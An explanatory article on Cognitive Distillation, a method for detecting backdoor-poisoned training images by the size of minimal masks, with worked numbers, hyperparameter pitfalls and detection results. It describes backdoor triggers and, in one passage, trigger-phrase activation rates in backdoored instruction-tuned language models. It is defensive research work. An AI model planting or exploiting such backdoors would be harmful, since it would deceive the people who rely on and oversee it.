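The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales the step for each variable using running averages of its recent gradients. Huang and colleagues set both averaging constants to 0.1 instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999, so the newest gradient dominates and each variable moves by roughly the learning rate at every step.

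| Data | $\alpha$ for CD-L | $\alpha$ for CD-F | $\beta$ | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32×32 pictures in ten classes) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| GTSRB (32×32 German traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet subset (224×224 photographs, 200 classes) | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.001 | not used | 1,000 | 300 | 0.075 |

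The last row comes from a separate experiment that looked for biases in a collection of face photographs, not for backdoors.

Gradient descent could push a mask value below 0 or above 1, so the search adjusts an unrestricted variable $w$ for each pixel and converts it to a mask value with a scaled tanh function, such as $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$. This function approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, so the mask norm is a sum of fractions rather than a count of pixels. A norm of 20 could mean 20 pixels kept almost fully or 200 pixels kept at a tenth of their strength.

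The README for the released code, *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, includes an example call with the CD-L settings for CIFAR-10, which are a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps, and weights of 0.01 and 10. The code uses "gamma" for the weight that the paper calls $\alpha$, while the paper uses $\gamma$ for the sensitivity of the detection threshold. Setting the code's gamma to 1, in the belief that it controls the threshold, would multiply the penalty on each pixel by 100 and empty most of the masks.

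The README also computes the cognitive pattern as the picture multiplied by the mask, which leaves the removed area black. The black version is fine for looking at the pattern, but running the model on it isn't a fair test of whether the pattern is sufficient, because the search fitted the mask using random filler colours.

### A worked example

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each pixel the mask keeps adds 0.01 to the loss, so keeping all of them adds 10.24. Ignoring the total variation term, the mask keeps a pixel only if dropping it would increase the output difference, summed over the ten logits, by more than 0.01.

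The table compares a clean picture with a poisoned one. The output differences are invented to show how the trade-off works.

| Pixels kept | Cost of the mask | Clean: output difference | Clean: total | Poisoned: output difference | Poisoned: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.24 | 0 | 10.24 | 0 | 10.24 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 1.5 | **5.50** | 0.1 | 4.10 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 14 | 14.20 | 0.5 | **0.70** |
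| 0 | 0 | 18 | 18.00 | 25 | 25.00 |

Of these four options, keeping 400 pixels gives the lowest total for the clean picture. Going from 400 to 20 would lower the mask penalty by 3.80 but increase the output difference by 12.5. For the poisoned picture, the same cut increases the output difference by only 0.4, because the 20 remaining pixels contain the part of the trigger that the model responds to. Removing those pixels too would lower the penalty by another 0.20 but increase the output difference by 24.5. The mask norms are therefore 400 for the clean picture and 20 for the poisoned one, and the detector relies on this gap.

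With the same invented numbers, a badly chosen $\alpha$ gives both pictures masks of the same size, so the mask norm no longer separates them. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the clean picture has its lowest total, 16.0, with 20 pixels, so both pictures keep only 20. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the penalty per pixel is so small that both keep all 1,024.

The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would leave its predicted labels unchanged but make every output difference ten times larger. The search would then behave as if $\alpha$ were ten times smaller. A mask norm of 100 on one network therefore can't be compared with a norm of 100 on another.

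Implementation details also affect the relative penalty on each pixel. The published formula sums the differences over the logits. If an implementation averages them instead, the penalty on a ten-class model becomes ten times as large relative to the difference term. The README doesn't specify which the code does, so 0.01 may not carry over to another implementation.

The paper also gives no formula for the total variation term. The term must be scaled down somehow, because the search does isolate small triggers, and a plain sum of absolute differences between neighbouring mask values would prevent that. Under a plain sum, a single kept pixel surrounded by removed ones differs from four neighbours, which would add 40 to the objective at $\beta = 10$. Keeping the entire picture would add only 10.24, all from the mask norm, because a uniform mask has no total variation. If the term is an average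 over the 1,024 pixels, the isolated pixel adds about 0.04 through total variation, four times the 0.01 it adds through the mask norm. That would be enough to discourage specks without ruling out a compact patch.

### How much the weights matter

Huang and colleagues varied each weight on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC on training sets in which 5% of the pictures were poisoned. They tried $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. Detection was stable against all attacks between 0.005 and 0.05, a tenfold range around the value they used. They also tried $\beta$ at 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100. Small values gave sparse masks and large values gave smooth ones, but detection hardly changed.

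So within this range, the smoothness of the mask matters much more for visual inspection than for detection. But the range doesn't include $\beta = 0$, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would work as well without the total variation term.

The results for $\alpha$ are averages over several network architectures, so one architecture could be more sensitive than they show. The range that was stable on CIFAR-10 also doesn't extend to other kinds of data. The CD-L setting for the ImageNet pictures, 0.001, lies outside it. These pictures have 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, so at $\alpha = 0.01$ a full mask would add about 502 to the loss instead of 10.24. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.001 reduces this to about 50.

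To choose $\alpha$ for a new model, Huang and colleagues suggest extracting patterns from a few pictures and checking whether they concentrate on the main object. This check doesn't require known poisoned pictures, which a defender is unlikely to have. However, it relies on judgement and works best when the pictures have an obvious main object. A defender inspecting medical scans or satellite images might find it harder to tell a good mask from a bad one.

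The defender has to keep both weights the same for every image, because Fong and colleagues' objection to such weights applies here too. If the defender tuned $\alpha$ separately for each image, a small mask might only mean that $\alpha$ was large.

### Differences from LIME and meaningful perturbations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods for explaining individual predictions. LIME divides a picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of them, runs the model on each altered picture and fits a simple model $g$ to the results. If $z'$ lists which super-pixels are present in the altered picture $z$, LIME minimises

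$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the probability of the class the user wants explained, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered images that are close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ limits the complexity of $g$. For images, $g$ is a weighted sum over at most $K$ super-pixels. Each weight estimates how much its super-pixel counts for or against the class.

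LIME has a clear advantage for a defender because it needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. But the user chooses $K$, the maximum number of super-pixels in the explanation, in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 10 in an example with Google's Inception network. With this limit fixed, the number of super-pixels is a weak sign of whether a picture is poisoned. Cognitive Distillation instead fixes the penalty per pixel and lets the pattern's size vary from picture to picture, so the size can serve as a score.

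LIME is also coarse, since a trigger of a few pixels may share a super-pixel with ordinary background. It was slow too, taking around ten minutes to explain each Inception prediction on 2016 hardware. Ribeiro and colleagues describe another limit that matters for full-image triggers. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", the presence or absence of particular super-pixels can't explain why, because the tone is everywhere. Cognitive Distillation finds small masks even for full-image triggers such as colour filters and warps, though a pixel mask might seem to face the same difficulty.

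Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbations method is more similar to Cognitive Distillation. Huang and colleagues contrast it with their own method by describing it as a deletion search, but it also has a preservation version. That version still differs from Cognitive Distillation in two ways. It follows the score of one chosen class and uses the same type of filler throughout, usually blur, while Cognitive Distillation matches the whole output and changes the filler colour at every step.

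The formula to use when reimplementing the comparison is the one in Fong and Vedaldi's original paper, which minimises the chosen class's score and so deletes the evidence for that class. The version in Huang and colleagues' appendix minimises the classification error for the class plus a penalty for the area removed. Both terms favour leaving the picture almost intact, so this version wouldn't delete the evidence.

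### From a mask to an alarm

The detector uses only the mask norm and ignores where the mask lies and what it looks like. To set the threshold, the defender runs the search on a small set of pictures known to be clean and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their mask norms. The detector then flags a picture if

$$\|m\|_1 \le t, \qquad t = \mu - \gamma\sigma.$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives fewer false alarms but misses poisoned pictures whose masks are only moderately small. Huang and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ in their fixed-threshold tests and used 1% of the clean training set (500 pictures for CIFAR-10). If clean mask norms followed a normal distribution, about 16% of clean pictures would fall below this threshold, which is close to the false positive rates they measured for most attacks. Under the same assumption, 10,000 clean pictures would produce about 1,600 false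 alarms at $\gamma = 1$, about 230 at $\gamma = 2$ and about 13 at $\gamma = 3$.

The defender can raise $\gamma$ further when the mask norms of clean pictures vary less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that clean norms average 400 with a standard deviation of 100. Then $\gamma = 3$ puts the threshold at 100, and a poisoned picture with a norm of 20 is still well below it. With a standard deviation of 150, the same $\gamma$ would put the threshold at $-50$, and the detector would flag nothing because a mask norm can't be negative.

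When a defender has no pictures known to be clean, Huang and colleagues suggest computing the mean or median norm over the whole training set and flagging pictures far below it. The poisoned pictures then affect the threshold. In the example with a standard deviation of 100, if 5% of the set is poisoned and every poisoned picture has a norm of 20, the mean falls to 381 and the standard deviation rises to about 128. At $\gamma = 2$ the threshold is about 125, which still flags every poisoned picture, but at $\gamma = 3$ it is about $-3$ and flags none. The defender can avoid this by removing a fixed share of pictures with the lowest mask norms, but then has to guess how many are poisoned.

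## Why is the minimal pattern small even when the trigger covers the whole image?

Huang and colleagues found that, on their backdoored models, pictures with a colour-filter trigger had smaller Cognitive Distillation masks than clean ones, even though the filter changes every pixel. The mask marks the part of the picture needed to reproduce the model's output. Masks were also smaller for pictures with blended patterns, warps and faint noise. If these triggers had produced masks covering most of the picture, a detector that flags small masks would have missed them.

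They conjecture that a trigger's link to its label is simpler than a natural object's, so the network doesn't have to learn the whole trigger. This fits earlier findings they cite that networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones.

Suppose the trigger is a set of faint stripes across the whole picture. Training changes a network only while it makes errors on the training pictures. Once a few stripes are enough to produce the attacker's label, the error on poisoned pictures is close to zero, so training does little to make the network use the other stripes. Most natural classes have no single feature this reliable. Cats have fur and pointed ears, but so do some dogs, so the network has to combine several features to tell them apart.

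This account has two versions. The network may have learned one particular part of the trigger and not respond to the rest, or it may respond to any large enough part. Both versions produce small masks, but a defender who covers the part marked by the mask stops the trigger from working only in the first case. Huang and colleagues lean towards the first version, suggesting that the model ignores much of the trigger.

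### Masks for eleven attacks

Huang and colleagues ran 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. For each one, they poisoned 5% of the training pictures, trained a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier), and extracted cognitive patterns from the poisoned pictures. Three attacks use patches or scattered pixels, and for these the masks picked out the key parts of the trigger. The other eight use full-image triggers.

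| Attack | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Blend | Overlays a faint Hello Kitty image |
| SIG | Adds a faint repeating signal |
| CL | Adds a patch and adversarial noise |
| FC | Adds noise optimised for each picture |
| DFST | Restyles the picture with a generative network |
| Nashville | Applies an Instagram filter |
| Smooth | Adds a change designed to leave few traces in the picture's frequencies |
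| WaNet | Warps the picture |

For all eight, the masks were small, scattered, and away from the main object. The mask for a clean picture was large and followed the object.

Two of the eight attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. CL's trigger includes a patch, so a small mask may just mark the patch. WaNet's original settings made the trigger too weak when the attacker could only poison data, so Huang and colleagues refined the warping grid to 32 by 32, the same resolution as the images. A warp that can vary from pixel to pixel may leave more local detail than WaNet's usual smooth warp, which would make it easier to recognise from a small piece.

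A small mask norm can also mean that the model responds to a faint version of the trigger over a large area, rather than to a small region. When Huang and colleagues kept every pixel with a mask value above 0.05, they kept about 40% of the picture for the full-image attacks, or about 410 of 1,024 pixels. If most of those values were close to 0.05, the mask norm would be little more than 20.

### Training with part of the trigger

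To test their explanation, Huang and colleagues cut the triggers down to the parts that the masks had marked and used them to plant new backdoors. For each poisoned training picture $x_{bd}$ with clean original $x$, they rounded the mask to 0 or 1 at the threshold of 0.05 and built

$$x'_{bd} = m \odot x_{bd} + (1-m)\odot x.$$

Each new picture carries the trigger where the mask is 1 and is clean everywhere else. Models were trained on these pictures and then tested with the original, complete triggers. The attack success rate stayed close to its original level for every attack, even though the full-image triggers covered only about 40% of the picture during training. It rose slightly for FC, SIG and WaNet.

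Pasting part of a filtered picture onto a clean one leaves visible seams, and a network could learn the seams instead of the filter. The tests used complete triggers, which have no seams, so a network that relied on seams would have failed.

The experiment shows that training on part of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor that the whole trigger activates. The detector instead needs a model trained on the whole trigger to respond to part of it. A more direct test would give the original model pictures with only the marked part of the trigger, then pictures with only the unmarked part. If both parts activated the backdoor, the model would be responding to any large enough part of the trigger, and the marked part would be no better a guide to the trigger's location than the unmarked part.

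There is also no comparison with randomly chosen pixels. If the trigger is a repeating signal, a random 40% of it might plant the backdoor just as well. The masks also differ across the 2,500 poisoned pictures (5% of the CIFAR-10 training set). Unless the masks all fall in the same places, the training set as a whole still contains nearly every part of the trigger. The network could then learn the whole trigger from different pieces, and the variety might even help, which could explain the slight increases.

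The detector needs part of a trigger to be enough to activate the backdoor, and some outside evidence supports this. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) notes that partial triggers have been quite effective against convolutional image networks. The language models in that study behaved differently. One model's backdoor responded to the phrase "tell me seriously" 99.23% of the time, but to "seriously" alone only 20.94% of the time. So a backdoor doesn't have to respond to fragments of its trigger, and an image model trained to require the whole trigger could in principle produce larger masks.

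### Finding part of the trigger and disarming all of it

A mask that marks enough of the trigger to force the label doesn't necessarily mark enough to remove it. This is the problem of the two redundant yellow spots on a larger scale. Divide a striped picture into $n$ equal blocks and suppose that any $k$ of them are enough to force the attacker's label. The preservation search returns $k$ blocks. To change the label, a defender has to leave fewer than $k$ blocks visible, which means covering at least

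$$n - k + 1$$

of them. With 16 blocks, of which any 2 are enough, the search returns 2 and the defender has to cover 15. With 16 blocks of which any 8 are enough, the numbers are 8 and 9. For triggers of this redundant kind, the smaller the pattern, the easier the picture is to detect and the harder it is to repair. Covering 15 of 16 blocks would also hide almost everything the model needs to find the correct label.

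The formula is a special case of a general relation between the two searches, which *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) restates. Each minimal sufficient set is a minimal set that shares an element with every minimal label-changing set, and vice versa. A defender who knew all the sufficient sets could therefore work out what to cover to change the label. But Cognitive Distillation returns only one, and the 16-block example has 120 sufficient pairs.

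The relation uses a strict definition of "sufficient": the label must stay the same whatever the other pixels contain. Kelly and Chockler similarly prove that, for masked images, a set of pixels that keeps the label under every partial masking of the rest overlaps every region whose removal changes the label. Cognitive Distillation replaces the removed pixels with a uniform colour and doesn't test the partial maskings, so even this overlap isn't guaranteed. The overlap could also be a single pixel, which would help little in deciding what to cover.

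Repeating the search can find more of the trigger. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes such a procedure for explaining ordinary predictions. It looks for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the model's confidence above a chosen threshold. To find one, the procedure repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, until every pixel is masked. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. After masking this first subset, it searches the remaining pixels for another, and stops when the pixels still unmasked no longer support the decision.

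Carter and colleagues prove that masking all the subsets together changes the decision, provided that the subsets don't fill the whole input. They also show that the procedure returns each group of pixels separately if any one of several groups is enough, and returns a single subset containing all the groups if the model needs them all at once. The number of subsets found in a poisoned picture would therefore help show which version of Huang and colleagues' account is right. One subset would suggest that the network relies on a particular part of the trigger, while many would suggest that it responds to any part. In the example with 16 blocks, the procedure would find eight pairs, which together cover the whole picture. The procedure is slow, taking about 525,000 model evaluations to find a single subset for a CIFAR-10 picture.

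The position of a sufficient subset can also depend on the search algorithm. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran two versions of the procedure on CIFAR-10 networks. For one network, the original version found pixels concentrated along the bottom border, which they traced to how the algorithm breaks ties. A faster, gradient-based version tended to select pixels near the edges of the image. Both sets of pixels were sufficient for the model's prediction. Huang and colleagues conclude that the position of a cognitive pattern reveals the core of the trigger. This is reasonable for patches, but with a redundant full-image trigger, the position may only show which of many equivalent pieces the optimiser found first.

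NEO doesn't try to locate full-image triggers, and Udeshi and colleagues list such distributed triggers as its particular weakness. On a picture with redundant stripes, as with the two yellow spots, NEO would find nothing, while Cognitive Distillation could flag the picture but not repair its label. Even completely repairing one picture would leave the model vulnerable, because patterns that look quite different from the original trigger can activate the same backdoor, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows.

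### Clean pictures that depend on a few pixels

The detector also relies on clean images having large minimal patterns, an assumption that research on models without backdoors casts doubt on. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for small combinations of patches that kept at least 90% of the model's original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten or fewer patches, at most about a fifth of the image, were enough.

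Many photographs also had more than one such region, so redundancy isn't unique to triggers. Shitole and colleagues report conflicting figures for how common this is. In one summary of their widest search, photographs have an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions and most commonly have two, but in another, 79% have only one.

The region that decides a label may not contain the labelled object. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) examines a photograph of a tennis player that a model labelled "racket". Part of the player's shorts was enough for the same label, with slightly higher confidence (0.25) than two regions that contained parts of the racket (about 0.23).

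Carter and colleagues (2020) found much smaller subsets. They call it overinterpretation when pixels that mean nothing to people give a model strong evidence for a class. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of a picture's pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. They then kept only 5% of each test picture, about 51 pixels, and set the rest to zero. The table compares networks' accuracy on the full pictures, on the 5% that the search selected, and on a random 5%. The last column gives the accuracy of new networks trained and tested only on the selected pixels.

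| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% | 92.49% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% | 94.96% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% | 92.60% |

With ten classes, random pixels give results no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the selected subsets averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full pictures. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed an average of 9.14% of a photograph to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. For a panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

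Carter and colleagues conclude from the last column that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals about the classes. This may overstate what the pixels contain, because the search chose them using the first network's prediction, so their arrangement may itself reveal the class to a new network. Carter and colleagues also gave one ResNet18's subsets to other networks trained on full pictures. Accuracy was only 25.8% to 29.2%, even for a second ResNet18, so much of what makes a subset sufficient seems specific to the network that selected it.

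A search that optimises only for a confident label can find tiny patterns in clean CIFAR-10 pictures, while Huang and colleagues found large ones in the same data. Differences between the searches probably explain this. The networks in the overinterpretation study were more confident on the selected 5% of pixels than on the full pictures, by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. Cognitive Distillation would penalise that rise because it matches the model's whole output. Its changing filler colour and smoothness penalty also discourage scattered pixels that work only against one background.

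Across three models and three collections of photographs, Kelly and Chockler found that about 4% of a picture was enough to keep its label, but matching the original confidence as well took about 53%. If the same holds for backdoored models, a search that preserved only the label would find small patterns in clean and poisoned pictures alike. The size gap between them that Cognitive Distillation uses would then depend on how much of the output the method matches, as well as on the trigger being simple.

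Two other findings from the overinterpretation study suggest where false alarms might come from. The size of the sufficient subset varied considerably between predicted classes, so a single size threshold could flag some classes much more often than others. Misclassified images also had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, which is surprising because the model was less confident about its mistakes and should have needed more pixels to reach the same confidence threshold. A size-based detector may therefore flag ordinary errors as attacks. However, Carter and colleagues measured size with their own search, not with Cognitive Distillation.

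Averaging several networks in the study also made the subsets larger, apparently because each network relies on different pixels. This could help a defender, because if every network had learned the same trigger, averaging might enlarge clean patterns while poisoned ones stayed small. The study did not include backdoored networks, so it did not test this.

### Small masks without an attacker

For their separate experiment on bias, Huang and colleagues used the CelebA face photographs, which have labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as gender, hair colour and makeup. They trained a ResNet-18 with a separate classifier for each attribute. For each classifier $i$, they then took the 0.5% of pictures with the smallest masks and checked which other attributes were unusually common among them. If $P_j$ is the share of all pictures with attribute $j$ and $P_{ij}$ is its share among the pictures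 with small masks, the score is

$$s(j,i) = \frac{P_{ij}-P_j}{\max(P_j,\,1-P_j)}.$$

Suppose 15% of all faces have blond hair, but 95% of the faces with the smallest masks for gender do. The score is then $0.80/0.85 \approx 0.94$, close to the maximum of 1.

For gender, the two highest-scoring attributes were blond hair and heavy makeup. Earlier research had identified both as cues that networks trained on CelebA use to predict gender. Huang and colleagues found them without specifying in advance which attributes to suspect, which supports the idea that small masks point to shortcuts. Some other strong links they found, such as the one between beards and being male, are harder to call biases.

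The score isn't symmetric, because an attribute that 15% of faces have can't score below about −0.18, even if no face with a small mask has it. Huang and colleagues also list black and brown hair as negative cues for gender, but this may add nothing new, because if most of the selected faces are blond, few can have black or brown hair.

A high score also doesn't prove that the classifier used the attribute. Suppose 60% of the faces are women's, and two thirds of the women but none of the men wear heavy makeup, so 40% of all faces have it. If the faces with the smallest masks were a random group of women, heavy makeup would score $(0.67-0.40)/0.60 \approx 0.44$, even if the classifier never used it. A more direct test would be to cover the makeup or the hair and check whether the predicted gender changes.

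Nobody planted a trigger in CelebA, so a small mask is at most a sign that the model relies on a shortcut. The shortcut may come from an attack, a bias in the data or a harmless regularity. Huang and colleagues recommend examining images with small masks even in datasets with no poisoned images.

Further tests on the picture may not show whether the pattern is a planted trigger or an innocent shortcut the model learned. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which doctors had placed beside lesions they already suspected. Pasting such a ruler onto other pictures could change their labels too, so NEO's confirmation step might report it as a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally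 occurring features. Their detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, while Cognitive Distillation assumes that it needs the smallest mask. If an innocent shortcut needs an equally small mask, the defender has to find out how the cue got into the training pictures.

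## How accurately does mask size separate poisoned images from clean ones?

In the original evaluation, mask size separated poisoned images from clean ones well for most attacks. Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC for CD-L of 96.45% on training sets and 94.90% on test sets. However, the detector nearly failed in a few cases, and with the threshold they used, it flagged about one in six clean images. How much these false positives matter depends on what the defender does with flagged images.

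### What the evaluation covered

Huang and colleagues ran 12 attacks on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the 200-class ImageNet subset) and poisoned 5% of each training and test set. On CIFAR-10, they ran 11 attacks on five network architectures. On GTSRB, they ran only BadNets, with the same five architectures. On ImageNet, they ran BadNets and ISSBA on ResNet-18 and a sixth architecture, EfficientNet-b0. ISSBA uses an encoder network to hide a different faint pattern in each image. The experiments covered 64 backdoored models, 55 of them trained on CIFAR-10.

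The researchers trained all the networks without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping or cropping training pictures, because augmentation can weaken the attacks. The results may therefore differ for networks trained with it.

Cognitive Distillation was compared with five other detectors. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends other pictures over the input and flags it if the model's predictions hardly change. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both look for unusual deep features. The frequency detector is a separate network that checks the picture's frequencies for traces of a trigger. The isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning flags pictures that the model learns unusually fast, so it works only on training sets.

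| Detector | Average AUROC, training sets | Average AUROC, test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CD-L | 96.45% | 94.90% |
| CD-F | 92.66% | 91.74% |
| Frequency detector (CIFAR-10 only) | 84.62% | 82.51% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, isolation step | 83.61% | not applicable |
| Activation clustering | 82.60% | 73.21% |
| STRIP | 78.61% | 75.96% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.83% | 49.58% |

The frequency detector has the best average of the five, but that average covers only the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks. On those attacks, CD-L averages 95.55% in training and 93.58% at test, about 11 percentage points higher than the frequency detector.

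Some of the other detectors ran under unfavourable conditions. For example, spectral signatures requires the attacker's chosen label, which Huang and colleagues didn't provide because a defender wouldn't know it. STRIP's results also seem to depend heavily on the setup. Gao and colleagues report that STRIP made no errors in tests on GTSRB, but in this evaluation its AUROC for BadNets on GTSRB was 57.26% in training, not much better than guessing.

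### Patches, blends, warps and styles

The table shows the average AUROC for one patch trigger and five full-image triggers. The ISSBA row comes from ImageNet and the others from CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Trigger | CD-L, training | CD-L, test | STRIP, training | STRIP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 94.03% | 94.72% | 97.89% | 97.66% |
| Blend | Faint overlay | 93.47% | 93.44% | 84.55% | 83.02% |
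| WaNet | Warp | 95.69% | 96.08% | 84.98% | 84.64% |
| DFST | Style | 88.96% | 89.80% | 58.08% | 58.51% |
| Smooth | Style | 91.09% | 89.03% | 58.52% | 55.81% |
| ISSBA | Hidden pattern, different in each picture | 100.00% | 99.99% | 70.37% | 68.73% |

CD-L did slightly better on warps than on patches, so a larger trigger doesn't necessarily make a poisoned image harder to detect. This fits the finding that masks are small even for full-image triggers. CD-L did worse on the two style triggers in the table, but it reached 98.10% in training on the Instagram filter Nashville, so style triggers aren't always hard for it.

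STRIP did better than CD-L on the patch trigger but was close to guessing on style triggers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the blending step. A plausible explanation is that a bright patch stays visible when another picture is laid over it, while blending dilutes a filter's effect on colour across the whole image.

The near-perfect score for ISSBA may be due more to the pictures than to the attack. CD-L scored 100% against BadNets on the same ImageNet pictures, compared with about 94% on CIFAR-10. The ISSBA score also comes from only two networks.

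For most attacks, CD-L scored about the same on training and test sets. The main exception was CL, which combines a patch with adversarial noise; CD-L's AUROC for it fell from 98.75% on the training set to 85.31% on the test set. The drop was largest on GoogLeNet, from 99.25% to 65.27%, where the attack worked only 53.6% of the time. If the trigger fails to change the label, the model is probably still relying on the picture's ordinary content, so the mask should be of ordinary size, and missing the picture does no harm. But CD-L flagged only 28.4% of the poisoned test pictures for this model, so roughly a quarter of them must have fooled the model without being flagged.

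### How much depends on the network

Results differ widely between networks, which the averages by attack don't show. The next table gives CD-L's training-set results for each network, averaged over the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks from the individual results in Huang and colleagues' appendix.

| Network | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 91.0% | 95.71% (WaNet) |
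| MobileNetV2 | 96.6% | 80.3% | 81.15% (DFST) |
| VGG-16 | 95.9% | 71.4% | 86.37% (Smooth) |
| GoogLeNet | 95.8% | 77.8% | 73.66% (Blend) |
| PreActResNet-101 | 90.3% | 52.3% | 74.10% (BadNets) |

CD-L did best on ResNet-18, the network Huang and colleagues also used for their example masks and reduced-trigger experiment. Their evidence that backdoored models need only a small part of the trigger therefore comes from the network where mask size works best as a detector.

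CD-L's worst result on PreActResNet-101 was against BadNets, which is surprising because BadNets is the simplest of the attacks. Its AUROC was 74.10% and its AUPRC only 12.78%, while both were 100.00% on ResNet-18. The attack succeeded every time on both networks, so a weak trigger can't explain the difference. Other detectors did well on the same model, with AUROCs of 98.65% for STRIP and 99.58% for spectral signatures.

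Blend on GoogLeNet is similar. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, but CD-L's AUROC was 73.66% and its AUPRC was 9.30%. Ranking the images at random would give an AUPRC of about 5%, the share of images that were poisoned.

Huang and colleagues don't explain these failures. One possible cause is the penalty weight $\alpha$, which they kept the same for every CIFAR-10 network although the right value depends on the scale of the network's logits. The architecture alone can't be the cause, since CD-L reached 97.89% for Blend on PreActResNet-101 and 96.34% for BadNets on GoogLeNet. Huang and colleagues list only one result per combination of attack and network, so it is also unclear whether retraining the same network would reproduce the failure.

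Defenders can't easily tell whether the detector works poorly on their own model, because without known poisoned images they can't measure how many it misses.

### Why AUROC and AUPRC diverge

Across all 64 models, CD-L's average AUPRC was 76.78% on training sets and 71.69% on test sets, about 20 percentage points below its average AUROC. The training-set AUPRC was above 90% for 32 of the models and below 50% for 12. The other detectors did worse on this measure too: on training sets, activation clustering averaged 51.96% and STRIP averaged 32.88%.

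The two measures give different results because they weight mistakes differently. AUROC counts every pair of a poisoned and a clean image equally, regardless of where in the ranking a mistake occurs. AUPRC gives much more weight to clean images near the top of the list of suspects, because these lower the precision for every poisoned image below them.

Suppose two detectors use mask size to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 2,500 of them poisoned. Detector A gives 5% of the clean images smaller masks than any poisoned image. Detector B gives 5% of the poisoned images larger masks than any clean image. Both rank all the other images correctly.

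| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, smallest masks first | 2,375 clean, 2,500 poisoned, 45,125 clean | 2,375 poisoned, 47,500 clean, 125 poisoned |
| AUROC | 95% | 95% |
| AUPRC | 32% | 95% |
| Poisoned pictures among the 1,250 smallest masks | 0 | 1,250 |
| Poisoned pictures left after removing the 5,000 smallest masks | 0 | 125 |

Two of the real models show a similar contrast on their test sets. The rates in the last two columns are based on a threshold one standard deviation below the mean for clean images.

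| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet on ResNet-18 | 97.09% | 45.86% | 99.4% | 10.73% |
| Smooth on GoogLeNet | 93.52% | 71.78% | 88.0% | 15.51% |

CD-L looks better on the WaNet model by every measure except AUPRC. It caught almost all the poisoned images there with fewer false alarms but, as with Detector A, some clean images must have had smaller masks than many of the poisoned ones.

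Neither AUROC nor AUPRC is always better. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, warns that AUROC can mislead when one class is rare. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common view that AUPRC is therefore generally better for rare classes. Of the two imaginary detectors, Detector A suits a defender who wants to remove every poisoned picture from a training set and can accept losing some clean ones, although its AUPRC is much lower. Detector B suits a defender who wants to examine a short list of suspects.

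### What an alarm is worth at run time

A defender who checks images as they arrive has to pick a fixed threshold. Huang and colleagues report results for only one threshold, with $\gamma = 1$. At this setting, CD-L caught 88.39% of the poisoned test images on average and flagged about 17% of the clean ones. It caught at least 95% of the poisoned images for 36 of the 64 models, but only 44% for BadNets on PreActResNet-101 and 37.6% for Blend on GoogLeNet.

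On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was between 10.7% and 16.8% for every attack except FC, which adds optimised noise to each picture. For FC, it was between 33% and 37%. The false positive rate was lower on GTSRB, between 2% and 11%.

STRIP, with a threshold set the same way, made fewer false alarms but missed many more poisoned images. Huang and colleagues report its average TPR as 65.71% and its average FPR as 27.38%, but the individual results in the same table average about 54% and 13%.

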